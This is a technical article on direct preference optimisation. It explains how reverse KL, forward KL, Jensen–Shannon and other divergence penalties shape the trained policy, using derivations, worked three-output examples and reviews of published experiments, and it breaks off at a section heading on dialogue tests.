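# How the choice of regularisation shapes direct preference optimisation

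## Preference data, reference models and measures of distance

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generative model on human comparisons, in which people look at two outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*, as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first learns a score from the comparisons and then trains the model to score highly. Both methods reward outputs that people prefer and add a penalty, or regulariser, for moving far from a fixed reference model. The distance is usually measured by the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as the most popular variant as of 2026. There are many other measures, and using a different one can change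 the trained model.

### A model as a probability distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then samples the next token from those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a given prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs y, written π(y | x). An image generator likewise defines a distribution over images. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

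Preference training usually starts with a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection and has then gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers adjust it to make examples of good answers more probable. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model, π_ref. The policy starts as another copy, so the distance between the two is zero at the first step and grows from there.

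### From comparisons to a reward

In the standard procedure the fine-tuned model produces two answers to each prompt and a labeller picks the better one. The result is a preference pair. It records which answer won, but not by how much, and a training method needs numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies them. It gives each output a reward r(x, y) and assumes that the chance of preferring one output depends on the difference in rewards:

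P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and equals one half at zero. Suppose answer A has reward 2 and answer B has reward 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) = 0.731, so about 73 labellers in 100 choose A. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Reverse KL* that the logistic curve follows if the labeller's impression of each answer is the true reward plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and the labeller picks the answer with the higher impression.

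This is a strong assumption. If we add an answer C with reward 0, labellers must prefer B to C 73 per cent of the time and A to C 88 per cent of the time, which is σ(2). Human judgements may not fit that pattern. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons, and annotators differ among themselves. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists both as ways in which real data violate the model's assumptions.

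RLHF learns a reward under the Bradley–Terry model by training a neural network r, which outputs a single number, to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the data, where y_w is the preferred output of a pair and y_l the rejected one. This works well with plenty of comparisons. If 73 of 100 labellers chose A over B, the loss is lowest when the fitted rewards differ by log(73/27), or 0.99, which is very near the true difference of 1. With only four labellers it can fail, because there is about a 29 per cent chance that all four choose A, and then the loss keeps falling as the fitted difference grows without limit. In a real network, other data and the end of training eventually stop this growth, but where it stops has little to do with the true rewards. The fitted reward is also only an extrapolation for kinds of answer that nobody compared.

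### Why add a penalty

A policy trained only to maximise a learned reward will shift towards outputs that the reward overrates. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) documented an early case, in which training first improved the summaries but eventually made the learned reward negatively correlated with human preference. This is usually called over-optimisation, a term from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) attribute it to poor data coverage, because the policy drifts away from the outputs represented in the labelled data and towards outputs for which the learned reward is inaccurate.

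Hence the penalty. The general goal is to choose the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × D(π, π_ref),

averaged over prompts, where D is some measure of distance and beta (β) is its weight. With β = 0 the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. As β grows, the best policy approaches the reference model. The policy that maximises this expression, given the true reward and no limit on what the model can represent, is the regularised optimum. DPO's loss comes from the same expression, with reverse KL as D.

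The penalty has other purposes besides guarding against a faulty reward. Rafailov and colleagues also want it to preserve variety, so that the model does not give one high-scoring answer every time. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, add two more purposes, preventing language drift and preventing catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses skills it had before. A measure of distance that suits one purpose may suit another badly, and much of the disagreement over D arises because authors have different purposes in mind.

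### The two directions of KL

The KL divergence compares two probability distributions. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on which of the two comes first:

Reverse KL: KL(π || π_ref) = sum over y of π(y | x) × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Forward KL: KL(π_ref || π) = sum over y of π_ref(y | x) × log[π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x)]

The fraction π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) is the density ratio. It is above 1 when an output is more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and below 1 when it is less likely. Reverse KL is the average log density ratio over the policy's outputs. Forward KL is the average of the negative log density ratio over the reference model's outputs.

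A prompt with three possible outputs is enough to show the difference. In this example, the policy has almost stopped producing B and has moved most of B's former probability to C. All logarithms are natural.

| Output | Reference model | Policy | Density ratio | Term in reverse KL | Term in forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.025 | −0.04 | 1.48 |
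| C | 0.10 | 0.39 | 3.9 | 0.53 | −0.14 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.60 | 1.25 |

Nearly all of the reverse KL comes from C, where the policy places more probability than the reference model, and nearly all of the forward KL comes from B, where it places less. If the policy cuts B from 0.01 to 0.0001 and gives the remainder to A, reverse KL rises only from 0.60 to 0.65, while forward KL rises from 1.25 to 3.08. Forward KL becomes infinite if the policy gives B zero probability. If the policy instead keeps its original probabilities and the reference model's probability for C falls from 0.10 to 0.0001, with the difference added to A, reverse KL rises from 0.60 to 3.19 and forward KL only from 1.25 to 1.47.

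Reverse KL penalises a policy for dropping outputs, but the penalty is finite and often modest where forward KL would be infinite. An output that the policy never produces contributes nothing to reverse KL. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, goes too far in inferring from this that a policy can collapse onto a single mode (one cluster of likely outputs) without penalty. Probabilities must sum to one, so a policy that drops B has to move B's 0.40 to other outputs, which makes reverse KL at least −log(0.6), or 0.51. Putting everything on A makes it log 2, or 0.69.

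Textbooks call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. These labels describe fitting one distribution to another by minimising the divergence alone, whereas the objective in preference training also includes a reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that in common settings, such as a small beta, a penalty in either direction tends to favour a policy concentrated on a single high-reward region. More coverage is not always useful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for a small model on mathematical reasoning, and suggested that forward KL had kept the outputs more random than the task needed.

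The names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" can also mislead, because their meaning depends on what the policy is compared with. Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL between the training data distribution and the policy. This does not imply that fine-tuning keeps a model close, in forward KL, to the model it started from.

Nobody can compute either sum in full for real models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. Shah and colleagues describe the usual way to estimate reverse KL, which is to draw answers from the policy during training, compute their probabilities under both models, and average the log ratio. Estimating forward KL requires answers drawn from the reference model instead.

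### f-divergences

Both directions of KL are f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence between policy and reference model is the average of f(u) over the reference model's outputs, where u is the density ratio. The condition f(1) = 0 means that an output whose probability has not changed contributes zero, and convexity ensures that the total is never negative. Four f-divergences come up repeatedly in work on DPO. The table gives f for each, with the divergence's value for the three-output example, first as set out above and then with C rare under the reference model.

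| Divergence | f(u) | C has 0.10 under the reference | C has 0.0001 under the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | 0.60 | 3.19 |
| Forward KL | −log u | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² | 0.62 | 760 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the policy and the reference model from an equal mixture of the two. It is symmetric and cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, so it stays small in both columns. Chi-squared, at the other extreme, nearly matches reverse KL on the first example but is more than two hundred times as large on the second. This is because chi-squared, apart from a constant and a factor of one half, is the average density ratio over the policy's outputs, whereas reverse KL averages only the logarithm of that ratio. Huang and colleagues note that reverse KL is never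 more than twice chi-squared, while no such limit holds in the other direction.

Conventions for f vary between papers. Wang and colleagues omit the factor of one half from both the Jensen–Shannon and chi-squared functions, so a beta of 0.1 in their notation is equivalent to a beta of 0.2 with the functions in the table. Papers can also print different functions for the same divergence, because adding a multiple of (u − 1) to f doesn't change the divergence when u averages 1 over the reference model's outputs, as it does here.

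### Divergence, reference model and beta are separate choices

The "KL penalty" combines three settings that developers can change independently: the divergence, the reference model from which it is measured, and the weight beta.

The reference model is usually the supervised fine-tuned one. Lambert mentions earlier checkpoints from reinforcement learning as an alternative, and *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) studies penalties that use several reference models. For DPO on a public dataset, where the model that produced the answers may be unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues build a substitute by fine-tuning on the preferred answers. The choice of reference model matters whatever the value of beta because, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, two outputs with equal reward keep the proportions they had under the reference model when the penalty is reverse KL. If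 A and C in the example had equal reward, the regularised optimum would still favour A by five to one.

Papers write beta in different ways. The paper on multiple reference models writes the weight as 1/γ, so its γ of 10 is a beta of 0.1. Some developers also vary beta during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which applied a KL penalty to language models before DPO existed, either held beta constant or adjusted it to reach a chosen KL. Raising beta does not have the same effect as switching to a different divergence. In *ARMOR*'s (2026) reinforcement-learning runs with a reverse KL penalty, raising beta cut reverse KL sharply, but forward KL fell much more slowly.

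The same beta can produce penalties of different sizes under different divergences. If A and B in the first example have a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 2, moving from the reference model to the policy raises expected reward from 1.10 to 1.39, a gain of 0.29. With a beta of 0.3, the move improves the regularised objective under reverse KL, where the penalty is 0.18, but worsens it under forward KL, where the penalty is 0.37. An experiment that compares two divergences at the same beta therefore also compares two penalty strengths.

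## The case for reverse KL

When the distance is reverse KL, the penalised goal has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by turning that solution into a formula for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model, which gave a loss that developers can compute from preference pairs alone. The ease of this derivation is one argument for reverse KL. The others concern the policy that results from using it, and apply to RLHF as much as to DPO.

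### Deriving the DPO loss

For a single prompt x, the goal is to choose the policy π that maximises the average, over the policy's own outputs, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

To find the maximum, multiply each reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = sum over y of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

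Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π*:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

If we substitute this for r in the goal, the reference probabilities cancel and the goal becomes

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π || π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the regularised optimum.

The earlier three-output example has reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, a reward of 1 for A and B, and a reward of 2 for C. With a beta of 0.3, the extra unit of reward multiplies C's weight by exp(1/0.3), or about 28. The weights are then 0.50, 0.40 and 2.80, and dividing by their total gives optimal probabilities of 0.135, 0.108 and 0.757.

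Developers cannot apply this recipe directly to a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But Z(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. When we subtract one reward from the other, the β log Z(x) terms cancel:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]).

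This expresses human preferences through the optimal policy, with no separate reward. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy in training in the place of π* and fit it to the data in the way that RLHF fits a reward network. The DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]),

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The quantity β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward of an output. The expression inside σ is also beta times the difference between two margins, where a margin is the log-probability of the preferred output minus that of the rejected one, first under the policy and then under the reference model. A training step therefore needs the probabilities of two existing answers under two models. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that RLHF usually relied on in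 2023, needs a trained reward network as well, and has to generate new answers throughout training.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward in this form does not restrict which rewards DPO can learn. Rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and each such family contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref). The proof requires a positive β and a reference model that gives every output nonzero probability.

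The cancellation was the original reason to pair DPO with reverse KL, but Wang and colleagues showed later in 2023 that several other f-divergences allow it too.

### What a training step does

For each pair, a step of gradient descent raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the push is proportional to

β × σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w).

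At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and σ is 0.5 for every pair. It then shrinks for pairs the policy ranks correctly and grows for pairs it ranks wrongly. With a beta of 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, σ is 0.27 when the policy's margin is 10 above the reference model's and 0.73 when it is 10 below. With a beta of 0.5, which they used for summarisation, σ is 0.007 when the margin is 10 above. Beta therefore controls how far the policy's margin can move from the reference model's before a pair loses its effect.

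The reference model enters the gradient only through the σ factor. Without that factor, training would push the probabilities of the two answers apart indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried a similar method, unlikelihood training, and on summarisation it produced text that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

### How far the optimum can move

Under reverse KL, the optimal policy's probability for an output is proportional to the reference model's probability times the exponentiated reward. If the reference probability is zero, a faulty reward therefore cannot make the optimal policy produce that output, however high the score. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence do not guarantee this, because both can stay finite when the policy produces outputs that the reference model never would.

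In a language model this protection is a matter of degree, because the network gives every token some probability. Consider an output with a reference probability of one in a trillion and a reward 1 higher than that of all other outputs. With a beta of 0.1, its weight rises by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, and the optimal policy produces it only about twice in 100 million answers. With a beta of 0.03, the factor is about 3 × 10^14, and the optimal policy produces it more than 99 per cent of the time.

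There is also a limit on the total distance. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, derive it from the fact that a policy could simply stay at the reference model and pay no penalty. The optimum must do at least as well, so the reward it gains has to cover the penalty it pays:

KL(π* || π_ref) ≤ (gain in expected reward) / β.

The formula for the optimum implies that its reverse and forward KL always add up to the reward gain divided by beta, so neither can exceed that amount. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a beta of 0.1 therefore keeps the reverse KL at 10 or below. In the three-output example, expected reward rises from 1.10 to 1.76, which gives a limit of 2.19. The reverse KL is 1.21, and the forward KL is the remaining 0.98.

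The bound gives only limited support for reverse KL. The comparison with leaving the policy unchanged works for any divergence, so it mainly supports having some penalty. Yamamoto and Kawahara also warn that the bound applies to the ideal optimum, which a policy can overshoot if training goes on too long. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that a small reverse KL does not imply small density ratios. When beta is 0.1, the one-in-a-trillion output has a density ratio of about 22,000 but contributes only 0.0000002 to reverse KL.

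### Adding up over tokens

The log density ratio of an answer is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so DPO's implicit reward also adds up token by token. If each token in a 100-token answer is 5 per cent more likely under the policy than under the reference model, the density ratio of the whole answer is 131, but its logarithm is only 4.9. With a beta of 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.49. An answer twice as long, with the same ratio at each token, would have twice the implicit reward.

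The divergence splits in the same way. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives the rule that the reverse KL between two models over whole answers equals the sum of the KL divergences between their next-token distributions, averaged over answers sampled from the policy. Developers can therefore estimate the penalty token by token.

Other divergences share much of this advantage. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2023) proves that forward KL and Jensen–Shannon also split exactly into steps, whereas for total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) the steps give only an upper bound. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) explains that the chain rule takes the preceding text from whichever distribution comes first in the divergence, which is the policy for reverse KL and the reference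 model for forward KL. This makes reverse KL convenient for reinforcement learning, which already generates text from the policy. DPO generates no text during training, so it benefits only from the simple sum of log ratios.

### The reference model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) offers a justification beyond convenience. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, multiplies the probability of each possibility by the strength of the evidence for it, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The regularised optimum has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In the three-output example, the evidence for C is 28 times as strong as the evidence for A or B, which raises C's probability from 0.10 to 0.757. Halving β squares the evidence, which has the same effect as adding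 a second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength.

The analogy is easiest to see with a strict rule. Suppose a chatbot must never use a curse word. Bayesian conditioning removes every output that contains one and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same.

Korbak and colleagues contrast this with maximising reward alone, where the best policy collapses onto the highest-scoring output. They conclude that the objective itself causes the collapse, so even a perfect reward and a search of every possible output would not prevent it. Adding the reverse KL penalty changes the task to fitting a target distribution, π*, because maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising KL(π || π*), as the derivation of the optimum showed. Statisticians call this variational inference. It separates the choice of target from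 the choice of how to approximate it, and a developer can get either one wrong. It also makes training optional, since a developer who wants to enforce the rule against cursing can sample from the reference model and discard any answer that breaks it.

The formal argument in Korbak and colleagues' appendix sets beta to 1 and treats exp(r) as the probability that an output is "optimal", which requires rewards of zero or below. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for a general beta without interpreting exp(r) as a probability, so the result does not depend on these restrictions.

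This is probably the best argument that the penalty helps define what the model should become, at least for anyone who thinks the reference model is a sensible prior. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as beta, which controls the strength of the penalty, and does not explain why reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in earlier RLHF experiments. Developers also do not have to use reverse KL to approach the target. Korbak and colleagues cite Generative Distributional Control, which minimises forward KL to a target distribution and performs comparably. A reverse KL penalty defines the Bayesian target, but either direction of KL can then measure how close the policy is to it.

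### A place in two families of divergence

Reverse KL also has an unusual mathematical status. Besides the f-divergences there is a second large family, the Bregman divergences. Each starts from a convex function G defined on distributions. The divergence of P from Q is the gap at P between G and its tangent at Q:

D(P, Q) = G(P) − G(Q) − ⟨∇G(Q), P − Q⟩,

where ∇G(Q) is the slope of G at Q and the angle brackets denote the sum of products over all outputs. If G is the sum of p log p, the result is the KL divergence. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, prove that KL is the only divergence in both families, apart from multiples of it.

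KL is both an f-divergence and a Bregman divergence. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a sign of KL's theoretical advantage. An f-divergence is an average, so researchers can estimate it from samples, and Bregman divergences are well suited to constrained optimisation. The DPO derivation illustrates the second benefit. Any policy π falls short of the objective's maximum by exactly β × KL(π || π*), where π* is the optimal policy, so the shortfall is the same kind of divergence as the penalty. This holds for every Bregman penalty whose optimal policy gives all outputs positive probability, but not for f-divergences in general.

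The theorem applies whether the policy or the reference model comes first, so it does not favour reverse KL over forward KL. Uniqueness also depends on the probabilities summing to one. *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) restates the known result that a wider group, the alpha-divergences, belongs to both families when the totals can vary, but a language model's probabilities always sum to one. Membership in both families makes reverse KL easier to analyse, but gives no reason to expect that people will prefer the resulting outputs.

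### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO mainly against PPO. In their most controlled experiment, a model continued film reviews in a positive tone. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews, gave it 25,000 openings of two to eight tokens, and sampled four continuations of each, giving six pairs per opening. A pretrained sentiment classifier served as the true reward, and in each pair the continuation it rated more positive counted as preferred.

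The 22 training runs covered DPO with betas from 0.05 to 5, PPO with target KL values from 3 to 12, unlikelihood training, and ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred continuations. The comparison also included versions of PPO that received the true reward, which was the classifier's score. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the average reward and the reverse KL from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL, higher even than PPO with the true reward.

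DPO and PPO have the same objective here, so the gap between them reflects how well each method optimises it. The data also departed from the theory because the continuation with the higher classifier score was always labelled as preferred, whereas Bradley–Terry labellers with the same reward would sometimes have chosen the other one.

For the summarisation experiment, Rafailov and colleagues started from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning it on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. The human preference pairs came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, whose labellers had compared the outputs of a different but similar model. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' summaries against human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61 per cent of these comparisons and PPO's 57 per cent, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most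 probable token. At higher temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's was much less affected. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO's summaries won 36 per cent of comparisons with human-written ones and PPO's won 26 per cent.

In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. On the same comparison, GPT-4 favoured DPO in 54 per cent of cases when its prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47 per cent when the prompt did not mention concision. The main results used the concise prompt because it agreed better with the human win rates, but a lead of four points is small next to the seven-point difference between the prompts.

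Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B for dialogue on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. DPO matched or beat a compute-intensive alternative that samples 128 answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The public PPO model they tested did no better than untuned Pythia, so this experiment provides little direct evidence about PPO.

These experiments showed that DPO could replace PPO at the scale of 2023, and researchers still build on the DPO loss, as Yamamoto and Kawahara did in 2026. But none of the experiments varied the divergence, so the evidence for reverse KL over its alternatives comes from other work, including the accuracy lead that Wang and colleagues found and the online training runs in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*.

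### What the derivation assumes

DPO and the penalised objective lead to the same policy only under certain conditions, one of which is that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model for some fixed reward. The substitution that removes Z(x) writes each preference rate in terms of a difference in rewards. If people's preferences are cyclic (they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A), no set of rewards reproduces their choices, and the policy that minimises the DPO loss is not optimal for any reward that describes their preferences.

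The model must also be able to represent the optimum, π*, and Korbak and colleagues point out that a given network may not be able to. Zhao and colleagues make a related assumption, called realisability, that the true reward belongs to the class of functions their algorithm searches. If the network cannot represent π*, RLHF and DPO can produce different policies even with perfect optimisation. RLHF, with its explicit penalty, finds the representable policy with the smallest KL(π || π*), whereas DPO finds the one whose density ratios best predict the labels.

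Finally, there must be enough data of the right kind. The DPO loss contains terms only for outputs that somebody compared. Suppose labellers compare only A and B in the three-output example and choose each half the time. Any policy that keeps A and B in their original ratio of five to four then minimises the loss, whether it gives C a probability of 0.1 or 0.99. The penalised goal has a single best policy, but these comparisons are not enough to identify it. With unlimited comparisons that link every output to the others, only π* would minimise the loss. No real dataset comes near this, so in practice DPO relies on the network to generalise to outputs that nobody compared.

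## The case for other divergences: forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and mixtures

The usual objection to reverse KL is that it makes a model's answers too alike. A user who asks ten times for a story idea may want ten different ideas, but a model that favours one highly rated kind of story will keep returning to it. Wang and colleagues tried other divergences for this reason. They cite studies in which RLHF reduced the variety of a model's outputs, and one in which it left models expressing a limited range of political views. They attribute the effect to reverse KL being mode-seeking.

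Those studies examined RLHF as a whole, so they cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the reward, which also favours some outputs over others. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared penalties more directly, using reinforcement learning on mathematics and database-query problems where a program can check each answer. After training with a reverse KL penalty, or with no penalty, models could solve only about 85 per cent of the problems they had solved before. A reverse KL policy also used one style of solution where a forward KL policy used several. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties gave higher single-attempt accuracy than the standard method, and a higher chance of at least one correct answer in many attempts.

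Li and colleagues changed more than the divergence, however. They applied their new penalties only to the starting model's correct answers on problems it already solved reliably. Under forward KL, this amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct answers, which might preserve old skills regardless of the theoretical differences between divergences. Their result also conflicts with *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, where reverse KL did better on mathematics.

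### Replacing the divergence in DPO

Wang and colleagues' method, f-DPO, still maximises reward minus β × D(π, π_ref), but allows D to be any of several f-divergences. The difficulty is that the normalising constant Z(x), which cancels in DPO, seems not to cancel for other divergences.

Suppose we copy the reverse KL derivation for a general f, by computing a weight for each output and rescaling the weights to sum to one. If u is the density ratio and f′ is the derivative of f, this gives

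r(x, y) = β f′(Z(x) × u).

Under reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so Z(x) becomes a separate term and cancels in the subtraction. Under forward KL, f′(u) is −1/u, so Z(x) divides the whole expression and does not cancel. A developer would then have to estimate it from many sampled answers to every prompt.

The problem comes from the rescaling. Adding 1 to every reward cannot change which policy is best, yet under forward KL it changes the policy that this formula gives, so the formula cannot be right. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the rules of probability as explicit constraints. They attach a multiplier λ(x) to the requirement that probabilities sum to one, and a multiplier μ(y) ≥ 0 to the requirement that each output's probability is not negative. At the maximum, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which are the standard optimality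 conditions for constrained problems, require

r(x, y) − β f′(u) − λ(x) + μ(y) = 0, and μ(y) × π(y | x) = 0.

The second equation means that μ(y) can be positive only for an output with zero probability. If f′ falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, the best policy has no such outputs, because giving an excluded output its first sliver of probability would reduce the penalty at an infinite rate. Every μ(y) is therefore zero, and

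r(x, y) = β f′(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ(x).

Since λ(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt, it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model just as β log Z(x) did. The theorem requires the reference model to give every output nonzero probability, f′ to be invertible, and f′ to be undefined at zero. Reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon all meet the conditions on f′.

The last condition matters in practice. Suppose the three earlier outputs, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, now have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and beta is 0.2. With a chi-squared penalty, whose f′ is −1 at zero, the best policy is (0, 0.4, 0.6). Because the formula omits the positive μ for A, it would imply that B's reward exceeds A's by 0.2, when the true difference is 1.

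Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, sharpened the theorem. They prove that if f′ has a limit at zero, the substitution works exactly when that limit is minus infinity, and that f need not be convex. They choose f(u) = ½(log u)², which makes the implicit reward β log(u)/u. This peaks when u is about 2.7, so the loss does not reward making a preferred answer more than about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model.

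To compare a new loss, SquaredPO, with DPO, researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, using a beta of only 0.01. GPT-4 then compared the results with the reference model's summaries. DPO won 52 per cent of comparisons after one pass through the data but 35 per cent after four. SquaredPO stayed at about 51 per cent throughout, so it prevented the decline but hardly improved on the reference model.

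### The forward KL and Jensen–Shannon losses

Write u_w for the density ratio of the preferred answer and u_l for that of the rejected one. The losses for one pair are then:

Reverse KL (DPO): −log σ(β log u_w − β log u_l)

Forward KL: −log σ(β/u_l − β/u_w)

Jensen–Shannon: −log σ(½β log[u_w/(1 + u_w)] − ½β log[u_l/(1 + u_l)])

All three use the same four probabilities, so changing the divergence takes a line or two of code. The Jensen–Shannon loss includes the factor of one half that Wang and colleagues leave out of f.

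At the first step both density ratios are 1 and the forward KL loss has the same gradient as DPO, but the gradients soon differ. As the preferred answer becomes more likely, β/u_w can only fall from β towards zero, so with β = 0.1 this answer can add at most 0.1 to the expression inside σ. Meanwhile, β/u_l grows without limit as the rejected answer becomes less likely. A forward KL policy therefore fits its training pairs almost entirely by making rejected answers less likely.

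### What the optimal policies look like

For forward KL, substituting −1/u for f′(u) and solving for the policy gives

π*(y | x) = β π_ref(y | x) / (λ(x) − r(x, y)).

The value of λ(x) must be above the highest reward, or some probabilities would be negative. As λ(x) rises from that point, the sum of the probabilities falls steadily from infinity towards zero, so exactly one value makes them sum to one. In the three-output example, λ must satisfy

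0.1/λ + 0.08/(λ − 1) + 0.02/(λ − 2) = 1,

which gives λ = 2.023. The table compares the optimal policies. For Jensen–Shannon it uses a beta of 0.4, which is 0.2 in Wang and colleagues' notation.

| Output | Reward | Reference model | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.049 | 0.00002 |
| B | 1 | 0.40 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.002 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.974 | 0.872 | 0.998 |

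Under reverse KL, the density ratio falls exponentially with the reward, so each unit of reward lost divides it by exp(1/0.2), or 148. Under forward KL, it falls only in inverse proportion to the distance below λ. An output one unit worse than the best keeps about 20 per cent of its reference probability, compared with 10 per cent at two units worse and 2 per cent at ten. Advocates of forward KL want this coverage, but it applies to every output the reference model produces, including nonsense and harmful answers.

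Forward KL also does little to prevent large increases. Suppose C's reference probability is 0.0001 instead of 0.1, with the difference added to A. The optimal policy under reverse KL then produces C 3.5 per cent of the time, about 350 times the reference rate. Under forward KL it produces C 86 per cent of the time, or 8,600 times the reference rate. Forward KL penalises the policy for taking probability away from A and B, but as long as each keeps a small share, the rest can go to the highest-reward output, however rare it was under the reference policy. Moving this much probability to C is over-optimisation if C's high reward is a mistake.

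The problem is worst for outputs that the reference model never produces, since forward KL does not rule them out. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) notes that in this case, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and beta is below 1, data from the reference model may not be enough to identify the best policy without some knowledge of how the rewards of different outputs are related.

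In this example, the Jensen–Shannon optimum is more concentrated than that of either KL, even though the divergence looks like a compromise between them. Its f′ behaves like a logarithm at small density ratios, so poor outputs lose probability exponentially, as under reverse KL, but it levels off at large ratios, so big increases incur little penalty, as under forward KL. Even when C's reference probability is 0.0001, the Jensen–Shannon policy produces C more than 99 per cent of the time.

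The α-divergences are a truer mixture. They run from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1, and in between the optimal density ratio is

[β / (α(λ(x) − r(x, y)))]^(1/α).

For example, at α = 0.5 it falls with the square of the distance below λ. Smaller values of α remove poor outputs more thoroughly.

### The test on helpful and harmless dialogue

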